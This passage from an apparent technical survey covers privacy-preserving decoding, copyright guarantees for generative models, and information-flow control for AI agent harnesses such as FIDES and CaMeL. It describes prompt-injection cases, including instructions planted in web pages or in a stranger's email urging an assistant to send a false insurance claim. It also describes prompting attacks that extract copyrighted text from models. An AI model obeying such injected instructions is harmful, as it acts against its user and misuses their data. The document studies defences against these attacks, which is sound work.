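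In Alice's case, a separate metric for each task would fix one weakness of the plain inequality, which treats her insurer and her employer the same. The distance between cancer and a broken leg could be 0 for the email and very large for the insurance claim. But somebody would have to choose these distances for every task and recipient, and choosing them involves the same judgments that contextual integrity expresses in words.

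### Predictions that small changes cannot flip

An image classifier can mislabel a stop sign as a yield sign if someone puts a small sticker on it. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) used differential privacy to rule out such attacks up to a certain size. Their method, PixelDP, treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. It adds random noise to the image or to an early layer of the network, runs the network many times, and picks the label with the highest average score.

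The proof takes three steps. Let E[A_k(x)] be the average score of label k on image x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the noisy scores are differentially private, an attacker who changes x slightly cannot push the winning label's average below (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/exp(ε). Nor can the attacker raise a rival label i above exp(ε) · E[A_i(x)] + δ. The prediction therefore cannot change if the lower limit for the winner exceeds the upper limit for every rival, which is the case when

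E[A_k(x)] > exp(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + exp(ε)) · δ,

where the maximum covers all labels other than k. For example, let "stop" score 0.75 and "yield" 0.25, with ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ. An attacker can lower "stop" to 0.455 and raise "yield" to 0.412 at most, so the car still sees a stop sign.

A bound that permits small changes in the scores therefore keeps the prediction the same under every attack within the size limit, which is noninterference for those attacks. The program can only estimate the average scores, so the certificate has a small chance of error, which more runs reduce. The argument also requires a limited set of labels, one of which leads by a clear margin, whereas Alice's assistant chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds of times in a row, and often has several good candidates.

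On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, the method gave correct and certified predictions for 60% of the test images and lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. These certificates cover changes with a 2-norm (the square root of the summed squares) of up to 0.1, where each color value runs from 0 to 1. A change of 0.1 spread evenly over the image moves each value by about a twentieth of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

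Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, soon replaced PixelDP. It keeps the noise and the repeated runs but derives the guarantee directly from the shape of the Gaussian distribution, without ε and δ. The proof from differential privacy is valid, but smoothing was designed for this purpose and gives a much tighter guarantee. If 75% of the noisy runs produce one label and 25% produce another, smoothing certifies changes of up to 0.67 standard deviations of the noise, while the condition above certifies up to about 0.18 with the best choice of ε and δ. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) still built on PixelDP but listed Cohen and colleagues' work among the alternatives.

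### Differential privacy while the model writes

Private training does not protect the prompt, so protecting Alice's record requires a bound on how much the record can change the model's output probabilities during generation. A model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. If a new diagnosis moves every logit by at most c, each token's probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2c/τ), where τ is the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random as it rises. Ordinary training does not keep c small, so this gives no useful bound for an ordinary model. At temperature 0 the model always picks the top token, so any diagnosis that changes the top token violates the bound for every finite ε. Whether a model meets a bound therefore depends on the rule used to choose tokens, called the decoding rule, as well as on its weights.

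Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, changed the decoding rule to get a bound for selected parts of the prompt. Their method paraphrases a document as follows:

1. A tagger labels the sensitive tokens and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates.
2. The model reads a version of the document with placeholders for all these tokens and gives a public distribution for the next token.
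3. The model also reads one version for each group, in which only that group is visible, and gives a private distribution for each.
4. For each group, the program blends the private distribution into the public one, using as much of the private one as a fixed distance limit allows.
5. The program averages the blends, draws a token, adds it to the paraphrase and returns to step 2.

The distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the average squared ratio between two probabilities. Thareja and colleagues set the limit for each token between 0.01 and 0.10. Suppose there is one group, and the probability that the model writes "oncologist" next is 1% without the diagnosis and 40% with it. If the other words keep their relative probabilities, the blend may raise the 1% to about 2% under a limit of 0.01 and to 4.2% under a limit of 0.10.

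They tested the method with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on European Court of Human Rights cases in which annotators had marked private details. An attacker who knew the method, the weights and the rest of the document had to pick the true details from five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table gives the success rate of one standard attack and the perplexity, which measures how well each method's distributions predict the original document. A perfect perplexity is 1.

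| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 63% |
| Paraphrase with private details removed | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29% |
| DP-Prompt, temperature 0.75 | 4.26 | 57% |
| DP-Prompt, temperature 1.75 | 8.44 | 29% |

DP-Prompt is an earlier method that clips the logits to a fixed range, here 50 units wide, before sampling. Its two rows use the same weights and clipping, and the attack succeeds about half as often at the higher temperature. DP-Fusion preserves far more of the text than DP-Prompt at a similar attack rate, but it improves little on simply removing the private details. GPT-4o-mini judged which paraphrase retained more information, and it chose DP-Fusion over plain removal in 45% of comparisons at the strictest setting and 56% at the loosest. Thareja and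 colleagues call the gap in utility modest and expect it to widen for documents with more sensitive tokens.

The experiment is also better evidence of privacy than the proof. For a whole paraphrase, ε lies between 16 and 66, with δ = 0.001. Since exp(16) is about 9 million, an attacker with five candidates could be practically certain of the right one without violating the guarantee. With these settings, the conversion from Rényi divergence adds ln(1/δ), or about 6.9, so the formula cannot give a lower ε even for a secret with no effect.

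The guarantee covers only the tokens the tagger labels. Thareja and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf tagger missed 3.9% of the private details in the court cases. If misses are independent, the tagger has an 86% chance of missing at least one detail in a document with 50 of them. A perfect tagger for names and dates would still leave Alice's drugs and her ward in the public version. The method also fills each gap with as many placeholders as the hidden text had tokens, so the public version shows how long the diagnosis is.

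In DP-Fusion, two documents are neighbors if one contains a group that the other lacks, so two versions of Alice's record with different diagnoses are not neighbors. With δ = 0, if the model's output distribution for each version is within ε of its distribution for the record without a diagnosis, the two distributions are guaranteed only to be within 2ε of each other.

Limiting a source's influence on the output can also protect a model against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page that an assistant retrieves. Thareja and colleagues labeled each retrieved passage as a separate group, so no single passage could change the output much. Their attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against undefended models. With the defense, it never succeeded at three of the settings they tried, including one far looser than those in the table.

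### How a small bound per token adds up

Tschantz and colleagues prove that the ε's of the tokens in a text add up, even though each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose a decoding rule satisfies ε = 0.05 and δ = 0 for each token, so that changing the diagnosis changes any token's probability by at most about 5%. The total ε for a 200-token email is then 200 × 0.05 = 10.

This basic sum allows for the worst case, in which every token is as strong a hint as possible in the same direction. In a typical email, some tokens hint slightly at cancer and others slightly away from it. The advanced composition theorem, which Dwork and Roth give in their textbook, takes advantage of this. For k tokens, each with the same ε, and any positive δ, the whole text satisfies differential privacy with that δ and a total of

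ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (exp(ε) − 1).

For 200 tokens and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.05 × √(400 × 13.8) + 200 × 0.05 × 0.051, or 3.7 + 0.5, which is about 4.2. The probability of an email can then change by up to a factor of about 69 instead of 22,000, apart from the allowance for δ. The improvement depends on length, and below about 30 tokens the basic sum gives the smaller total.

Even a total ε of 4.2 is a weak guarantee for a diagnosis. If Alice's employer starts with a 5% suspicion of cancer, a factor of 69 could raise it to 78%. To bring the total for 200 tokens down to 1, the developer would need an ε of about 0.013 per token. A word with a probability of 30% under one diagnosis would then need a probability between 29.6% and 30.4% under every other. The model would get almost no use from the diagnosis, and a harness that withholds it would give ε = 0 with less effort. The total also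 grows with each email, and a second one of the same length would raise it from 4.2 to 6.3.

These totals are upper limits, and the true effect of the diagnosis on the whole email may be much smaller. Calculating that effect exactly would require comparing the probabilities of every possible email under both diagnoses, so developers add up bounds for single tokens instead.

### Other secrets and other observers

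A developer can allow private records a larger total influence on each token if that influence is spread across many people's records. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) generates synthetic text that resembles a set of private documents, such as hospital discharge notes. Neighboring inputs differ in one whole document, so the method needs no tagger. For each token, the model runs once without any private document and once with each of B documents. The program clips each document's effect on each logit to at most C, averages the clipped effects, adds the averages to the logits from the run without private documents, and samples the token. One document can therefore move a logit by at most C/B.

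Developers usually sample only from a model's k most probable tokens, because unlikely tokens make the text worse. If whether a token is on this list depends on a private document, the token's probability can jump from zero to a positive number, which makes the ratio of the two probabilities infinite. InvisibleInk avoids this by choosing the list from the public logits alone and extending it just enough to include any token that a private document could have moved into the top k.

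At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the synthetic discharge notes scored about 71 to 74 out of 100 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to real text. Generating them took 8 to 16 runs of the model per token, while an earlier method needed 64 to 128 runs per token to score 70 to 72. Notes that the model wrote without seeing any private document scored 68.6, so the private documents added only a few points.

InvisibleInk would not help much with Alice's email, which draws on one record. With B = 1, 200 tokens, a temperature of 1 and the same ε and δ, C would have to be about 0.12. Vinod and colleagues found that a C of about 1 leaves most of the differences intact, so at 0.12 the method would have to discard most of what the record adds.

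*DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) protects a user's documents from a different observer, the company that runs the model. A program on the user's computer represents each word as a point in space, adds noise to the point, and replaces the word with the one nearest to the noisy point. The remote model receives only the altered text. It processes long documents in pieces and keeps notes as it goes, and Liu and colleagues train it to do this despite the noise. The local program then puts the original words back into the answer.

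The bound here is exp(ε · d), where d is the distance between two inputs, so it has the same form as the bound in individual fairness. This guarantee hides the difference between two similar words better than the difference between two unrelated ones. Its ε values are not comparable with those of DP-Fusion, because they depend on how the program measures distance. At ε = 7, DP-MIND answered 72% of questions about altered texts of 448,000 tokens, while a model that read the same altered text all at once answered 9%. At 1.8 million tokens, DP-MIND answered 59%. But the program sends the user's question unaltered, and it does not protect the restored answer from anyone who later reads it. If the assistant used DP-MIND to write to Alice's employer, the company running the model would see "fracture" or some other substitute, but the employer could see "lymphoma".

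Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, return to protecting secrets in the training data, but do so as the model generates text. They fine-tune 128 versions of GPT-2 on overlapping halves of a private collection and choose one at random as the real one. The secret is which version they chose. All 128 versions vote on each token, and the program adds noise to the real version's vote in proportion to how much the versions disagree. A unanimous vote reveals nothing about the choice, so it needs no noise.

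This guarantee, PAC privacy, limits an attacker's average success over the random choice of version, whereas differential privacy limits the worst case over all neighboring inputs. It does this by limiting mutual information, a measure of how much the text reveals about the secret. If each token reveals at most b, T tokens reveal at most b · T. With b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, the limit is about 0.00023. An attacker trying to tell whether the real version learned from a given document can then improve on a coin flip by at most √(0.00023/2), or 1.08 percentage points. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani estimate that the actual leakage was about 17% of the total they counted.

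The voting also preserves more of what the model learned. After a million tokens, the method kept 98% of its non-private version's improvement in prediction over the public model. PMixED, the differentially private method on which Thareja and colleagues modeled DP-Fusion, kept 1% to 3%, because it has to divide a fixed ε among all the tokens.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also planted strings in the private collection and forced the versions trained on those strings to memorize them. In one test, an attacker could do no better than chance at telling whether the real version had learned from a planted string. The system still produced the string, at essentially the same rate whether or not the real version had memorized it, so hiding which documents a model learned from does not stop it from reproducing their text.

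## Copyright: a privacy definition turned into a rule for model outputs

Copyright law restricts copying, whether or not the copied text reveals anything about a person. In the United States, an author who sues for infringement must prove that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. The law protects a work's expression, such as its wording, but not its ideas or facts. Coincidental similarity is not infringement, so two poets who independently write the same poem can each hold a copyright in it.

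Suppose Alice writes a children's book with the help of a language model trained on a huge number of books. She can't tell whether a verse it suggests is copied from one of them. To limit the risk of such copying, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed a definition that resembles differential privacy. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proved that models can satisfy this definition and still let users copy training data word for word, and proposed a replacement.

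### Near access-freeness

The definition compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every copyrighted work C and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

The parameter k is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the allowance. At k = 0, the two models must have identical output distributions.

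A limit on copying follows in one step. Let V be the set of all outputs that are substantially similar to C. Adding up the inequality over every y in V gives

p(V | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(V | x).

A model that has never seen a work can reproduce it only by coincidence, and the chance of that normally shrinks exponentially with the work's length. If the safe model would write something close to a verse with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a model with k = 10 does so with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰. This bound holds for any set of outputs, including those a jury would find substantially similar, so nobody has to define similarity first.

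The safe model is likely to copy a work that is already in the prompt. If Alice pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, both models will reproduce it, and the definition permits this. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor when a user pastes copyrighted text into it.

### Two models trained on separate data

Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would be far too expensive, but Vyas and colleagues need only two. They split the training data into two parts so that each work appears in only one of them, and train a model on each part, q₁ and q₂. For any work, the model whose part lacks it serves as the safe model. The developer then releases a combination of the two,

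p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the minima over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A memorized verse is likely under one model and very unlikely under the other, so the minimum is tiny.

Since the minimum is never larger than q₁ or q₂, p is at most 1/Z(x) times as large as either. Z(x) is the probability that the two distributions have in common, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance, TV. For a given prompt x, the definition therefore holds with

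k_x ≤ −log₂(1 − TV).

If the distance is 0.5, k_x is at most 1, and the combined model is at most twice as likely to copy a work as the safe model. In an example from the paper, q₁ and q₂ each output a different memorized work half the time and otherwise draw from the same distribution, so their distance is 0.5. The combined model never outputs either work, and every other output is exactly twice as likely as under q₁ or q₂, so the bound cannot be improved.

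The method assumes that a work appears in only one item of the data. If a work can appear in up to m items, the developer needs up to m + 1 parts so that at least one part doesn't contain the work.

In a test with language models of 350 million parameters, the combined model predicted text slightly better than q₁ or q₂ alone. The k_x for a single token averaged 7% of the entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If that ratio held throughout a text, the chance of copying would still fall exponentially with the text's length.

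For images, Vyas and colleagues used a variant that draws from a model trained on all the data and rejects any image more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under q₁ or q₂. They added many copies of two pictures to a standard collection of small photographs and set k to 500. The filter rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 samples copied either picture. They estimate that a safe model would produce a given picture exactly with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ rules out exact copies, though it may not rule out close ones.

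### What it constrains compared with differential privacy

Near access-freeness limits the outputs of one finished model, so it specifies how the model behaves, whereas differential privacy for training limits how much one record can change the distribution of possible weights. A model whose weights contained the entire training set would fail completely at privacy, but it could still meet near access-freeness by never outputting that data. The construction also needs no added noise.

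Vyas and colleagues justify the looser requirement by noting that a few bits are enough to reveal a diagnosis, while a passage long enough for copyright protection contains many. A k of 10 lets an output become up to 1,024 times as likely, which is harmless for the verse above but would be far too weak to protect Alice's medical record. The inequality also limits only increases in probability, because copying a work less often than the safe model does is not a violation.

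Whether a model satisfies near access-freeness depends on the choice of safe model. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that a model can violate near access-freeness by always writing the same original text, even if its training ignored the data, because the safe models might almost never write that text.

### Two ways to copy from a near access-free model

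Cohen's first counterexample attacks the construction with a prompt that contains only a work's ideas. The training algorithm builds a lookup table from each work's ideas to its text, and the resulting model recites the text whenever a prompt matches an entry. Cohen suggests that a request for rhymed advice on getting ahead in life and coping with loneliness could return Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

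Suppose the book is in the first part of the data. Given the book's ideas, q₁ outputs the book with probability 1. The second model has no entry for the book, but like any sampling model it gives every text some probability, say 2⁻²⁰⁰ for this one. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is 2⁻²⁰⁰ for the book and zero for every other text. Dividing by Z(x), which is also 2⁻²⁰⁰, raises the book's probability to 1, so the combined model outputs it every time.

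The theorem still holds, because k_x is 200 for this prompt and the bound on the probability of copying is 2²⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 1. The full definition requires a single k for all prompts, but the construction provides only a separate k_x for each prompt, with no limit on its size. The attack uses a prompt where k_x is very large.

Experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model with a similar filter suggest that the problem extends beyond lookup tables. According to Cohen, the model copied a target picture in 0.4% of outputs when the prompt was the picture's original caption, and in 8.5% when the attackers optimized the prompt. Taking the best of many attempts raised these rates to 14% and 77%. The filter in these experiments rejected a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed k, so the original theorem does not directly apply to it.

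The second counterexample uses a fixed k, which can be arbitrarily small. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. The model under test answers the prompt "j" with a bit that is slightly more likely than not to match the j-th bit of the training data. At k = 0.1 it gives the correct bit with probability 0.536, which is 2^0.1 times one half, so it meets the definition on every prompt. A user who repeats each prompt often enough and takes the majority answer recovers the data. For a poem of 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, a standard bound shows that about 4,800 repetitions per bit, or 11.5 million prompts in total, recover the whole poem with a probability of 99%. At k = 1 the model can always output the correct bit, so 2,400 prompts are enough.

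This attack works because the definition limits only each answer separately. The k-bit limits add up, so m answers together can be up to 2^(mk) times as likely as under the safe model. Private training doesn't have this problem, since a single ε for the weights covers any number of prompts.

Cohen calls a training algorithm tainted if one fixed procedure, using the trained model and only the ideas of a work in the training set, can copy from any training set with probability above 99%. Someone could write the procedure before the training set exists, so it cannot contain the text it copies, and the fault must lie with the model. Both counterexamples are tainted. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings, but argues that no definition of provable copyright protection should allow a tainted algorithm.

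### How large a budget still means something

Developers can avoid the first counterexample by fixing the total allowance in advance for every prompt. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the method blends the safe model's distribution with that of a stronger model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and gives the stronger model as much weight as a per-token budget allows. This budget limits the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the original bound limits the largest ratio. The token budgets add up to a budget K for the whole response.

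He and colleagues tested this on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. The method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the stronger model and the safe one, with little loss of fluency or factual accuracy. With Llama 3.1 70B, it added only about 10% overhead to generation.

But a budget can be so large that it guarantees nothing. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) compares the budget with a work's surprisal, S, the negative logarithm of the probability that the safe model writes the work. A model that always recites the work has a KL divergence of exactly S from the safe model, so any budget of S or more allows a model to recite the work every time. The same threshold applies to the original bound on the largest ratio.

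Vijayavallabh uses a setting from He and colleagues in which the budget is 3 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 600 nats for a 200-token response. The median surprisal of a protected 50-token passage was only 160 nats. The budget also exceeded the surprisal of all 758 slightly longer passages that Vijayavallabh tested. At 0.5 nats per token, the total is 100 nats, which limits the probability of copying the median 50-token passage to 63%. This is still a poor guarantee because the budget limits only an average, so a model can recite a passage more than half the time if it stays close to the safe model otherwise.

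In practice the method protected against copying better than these bounds suggest. Across nine pairs of models, verbatim copying appeared only at budgets too large to guarantee anything. But when the budget was small enough to provide a guarantee, language models used as judges could not distinguish the output's quality from that of the safe model alone.

Vijayavallabh proposes generating n drafts with the safe model and letting any other program pick one. A text can be the final answer only if it is among the drafts, so its probability is at most n times its probability under the safe model. The budget for the whole response is log n, however long the response is. With 64 drafts, the budget is 4.2 nats and the bound for the median passage is about 10⁻⁶⁸. The budgets of several responses add up here too, so if a passage is spread over many answers, the bound limits it for only 38 prompts.

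The stronger model never writes any text under this method, much as a harness that withholds Alice's diagnosis keeps it out of her email. The answers therefore can't be better than the safe model's best drafts, and the largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks has only seven billion parameters. Producing the drafts also cost about 22 times as much as one response from anchored decoding.

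### Clean-room protection

Companies that want to make a product compatible with a competitor's sometimes use a clean room, where engineers receive a description of what the competitor's product does but never see it. Any similarity in what they build then comes from independent work. Cohen's replacement definition applies this idea to everything a user does with a model, including prompting it repeatedly, drawing on outside knowledge and editing the output, and only the final text is judged.

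Let D be the training data. For a copyrighted work c, the clean room is a model trained on D without any item that stems from c, including copies and derivative works. A user is β-blameless if, for every c, using the clean room gives her a probability of at most β of ending up with a text substantially similar to c or to any other copyrighted work from which nothing in D stems. The training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work when using the model trained on all of D. Here β measures how careful the user is, and κ limits her remaining risk of copying.

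Cohen proves that differentially private training gives this protection if the dataset is golden, meaning that at most one item in it stems from any given copyrighted work. It may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of the cover, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. If N is the number of copyrighted works from which something in D stems, (ε, δ)-private training on a golden dataset is (κ, β)-clean for

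κ = (exp(ε) · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

The proof starts from the golden condition, under which leaving out one work removes at most one item, so the real dataset and the clean-room dataset are neighbors or identical. Alice's conversation and edits are further computation on the weights, so they cannot weaken the bound. Her chance of copying that work is therefore at most exp(ε) · β + δ. Summing this bound over N works and adding β for all the works outside the data gives the formula. Without the golden condition, removing a work could change many items at once, and the factor exp(ε) would grow as quickly as it did for Alice's ten letters.

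The factor N makes the guarantee's conditions hard to meet. At ε = 5 and N = 200,000, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and a δ below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Cohen's own β figures for these two cases, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, are larger than the theorem's formula allows. This matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. On that conjecture, the toast writer can barely meet the requirement and the novelist falls far short. Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical for this reason, and expects that further assumptions could reduce N, since most works have nothing in common with what a given user is writing.

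With this repair, the guarantee is again a property of the training algorithm, so nobody can confirm it by examining the finished model. The repair therefore loses what made near access-freeness attractive as a specification of the policy. The guarantee also depends on a condition that not even the user can check. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can avoid copying works they know, except that they seem to do so every day.

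Building a golden dataset is difficult too. Cohen considers it hopeless for training a large model from scratch, but feasible, though expensive, for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. VaultGemma's private training would not qualify, because its unit of 1,024 tokens splits a novel into many items that come from the same work.

The guarantee has a further gap for fine-tuning, which follows from the definition of blamelessness. Suppose the existing model memorized a poem that isn't in the fine-tuning data, and outputs it when Alice asks for a verse about the sea. In the clean room she would use the same existing model and get the same poem. So by definition she is not blameless, however careful she was, and the guarantee doesn't cover her.

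When copying does happen, Cohen suggests that the model's provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts can examine the data and testify in court about how often the work appears, and nobody has to judge whether Alice was blameless.

### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that neither differential privacy nor near access-freeness can serve as a test for infringement, because both limit how much a work influences the output, and copyright law often encourages such influence. Anyone may draw on works whose copyright has expired, and on the facts and methods in works still under copyright. A court let CBS use an author's theories and evidence about the gangster John Dillinger because they counted as facts. Even protected expression can sometimes be used without permission. The US Supreme Court sided with the rap group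 2 Live Crew, who had copied much of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody.

The definitions can also miss infringement. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could reproduce what is original in her photograph without access to the photograph itself. Removing the photograph from the training data would change little, so a comparison with a "safe" model that still learned from the portraits would not reveal a problem.

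Choosing safe models that have seen a work but use it only lawfully, for instance in parodies, might fix the first problem, but Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this restricts the choice of safe models for other works. The released model has to stay close to the safe models for all works at once, which is possible only if those models are close to each other. If the safe model for Orbison's song reflects the song, the safe models for every other work have to reflect it too.

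Cohen agrees with these legal points but says it is a straw man to claim that anyone wants to reduce copyright to privacy. The aim is a condition sufficient to prevent infringement, so one that is too strict can be improved, while one that is too lenient fails. The golden condition addresses the Warhol case directly, because all 16 portraits stem from Goldsmith's photograph and the dataset could include only one of them.

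This answers the objection that the rule is too lenient, provided that somebody can trace which works derive from which, but it doesn't answer the objection that the rule is too strict. Private training limits the influence of a book's facts as much as that of its sentences, so a developer who uses it to avoid copying also gives up material that copyright law leaves free to use.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, object on legal grounds to the comparison with a safe model. Independent creation is a defense, but a defendant who did copy cannot avoid liability by showing that the same text would probably have come from somewhere else. They imagine a poet called Shmeats who independently wrote the same ode as Keats. Someone who copied it from Shmeats would infringe Shmeats's copyright, even if they would otherwise have copied it from Keats. They also point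 out that a safe model requires removing every duplicate of a work and everything similar to it, which is hard in practice.

Cohen concedes that the defense fails. If a model reproduces a work from its training data, the defendant had access to the work through the model, and a low k does not change that. Any protection near access-freeness offers comes from making similar outputs rare. A developer can therefore use the bound of 2^k to estimate the risk of copying before releasing a model, but not as a defense after copying has happened.

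Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also argue that a model able to generate a work may itself be an infringing copy, just as a Blu-ray disc is a copy of the film on it, even if nobody prompts it for that work. Near access-freeness by design allows weights that contain the whole training set, so it offers little protection against this claim. Private training at least limits what the weights can retain from any single item.

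## Noninterference proved for the program around a model, and attempted inside it

The assistant needs Alice's diagnosis for her insurance claim, so the harness has to let the model use it for that task and keep it out of the email to her employer. Information-flow control, a method from ordinary software security, does this by labeling data and checking the labels before anything leaves the system.

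### Labels on Alice's email

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, an agent harness from Microsoft in which a label can list the people who may read a piece of data. For Alice, such labels would work as follows:

1. Each field of her record arrives with a label. Alice, her employer and her insurer may read the dates. Only Alice and her insurer may read the diagnosis.
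2. A text that draws on several pieces of data keeps only the readers whom all of them allow. Once the model has read both the dates and the diagnosis, only Alice and her insurer may read what it writes next.
3. Before each tool call, the harness compares the label with the recipients. The employer is not on the list, so the harness refuses to send the email.

A label that permits fewer readers is higher, so the email's label is too high for the employer. The harness blocks even "I will be away for six weeks", because it cannot determine which parts of the prompt the model used. Noninterference compares two runs, but the harness can block a forbidden dependence by monitoring only one, because a label records everything that could have influenced a text. However, the harness also blocks many emails that reveal nothing.

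A second kind of label records whether data is trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything that draws on untrusted data is also untrusted. These labels protect against prompt injection. Suppose a stranger's email in Alice's inbox contains an instruction to send her insurer a false claim. The list of readers would not stop this, because the insurer is allowed to read her diagnosis. But once the model has read the stranger's email, everything it writes is labeled untrusted, and the harness can refuse to send it.

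If reading the diagnosis raised the label of everything that followed, the assistant could do little else for Alice that day. FIDES avoids this by storing such data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can write to the employer using the dates and put the variable's name in the insurance claim, where the harness fills in the diagnosis. When a task requires reading the hidden text, a second model without access to tools reads it and returns its answer in another variable. This is called the dual-LLM pattern.

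### What CaMeL and FIDES prove

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, builds the same division into its design. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model extracts information from emails and other untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks each value's sources and permitted readers, and calls a policy function before each tool call to allow or deny it. An instruction hidden in an email can change a value, such as an address, but cannot add a step to the plan.

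CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter tracks every flow, and its developers list such a proof as future work. CaMeL also has separate rules for each tool. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that such rules can express more than a simple comparison of labels, but that the guarantee then depends on developers writing every rule correctly.

FIDES comes with a theorem for a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of one particular sequence of agent steps on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two sets of data d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too. This is noninterference for a fixed sequence of steps, so it does not cover what an observer can learn from which sequence the agent chose. For example, if the assistant emails Alice's employer first for one diagnosis and the payroll office first for another, anyone who sees both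 emails arrive can learn something about her diagnosis from their order.

Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, they argue, full noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after a call that might have read a secret. Their proof treats the model as a deterministic function, so it does not cover sampled text. They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack, and with OpenAI's o1 it completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent under the same enforcement. Microsoft now offers FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

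Both systems check each tool call as it arises. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on CaMeL's whole plan before any of it runs. They translate the plan into a finite set of states, then use a model checker, a program that explores every path through those states. It confirms that the plan follows rules such as "the assistant never writes to the employer before Alice has approved the text". Because the translation allows for any number of passes through a loop, the check can reject a safe plan.

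### A language in which every program satisfies noninterference

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a much stronger result for LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for writing harnesses. Every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run that code. They designed LLMbda after finding that CaMeL's tracking missed some flows, both inside its interpreter and at the boundary with the ordinary program around it.

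LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with operations on a conversation with a model. A program can send a prompt, receive a response, clear the conversation, or fork it, which means working in a temporary copy and then discarding it. Every value and the conversation itself carry labels. Sending a prompt raises the conversation's label to cover the prompt, and each response inherits the conversation's label. If the response is code, everything it computes inherits the label too.

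A program can draft Alice's insurance claim by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, inserting the diagnosis and asking the model to write the claim. The draft gets the same label as the diagnosis, but the main conversation is unchanged, so it can still produce the email to her employer. A developer can therefore use the dual-LLM pattern when a task needs it, without building it into the architecture.

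The language treats the model as an oracle, a function that assigns a probability to each possible response to each conversation. The proof does not depend on how the model computes these probabilities.

Garby and colleagues call their property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Take two starting states that differ only in data hidden from an observer, such as Alice's diagnosis when the observer is her employer. Let μ(y) and μ′(y) be the probabilities that the program finishes with a result that looks like y to this observer. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs go on forever and the interpreter stops others for breaking a rule. The property requires a third set of probabilities ω such that, for every y,

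μ(y) ≤ ω(y) and μ′(y) ≤ ω(y), with Σ ω(y) ≤ 1.

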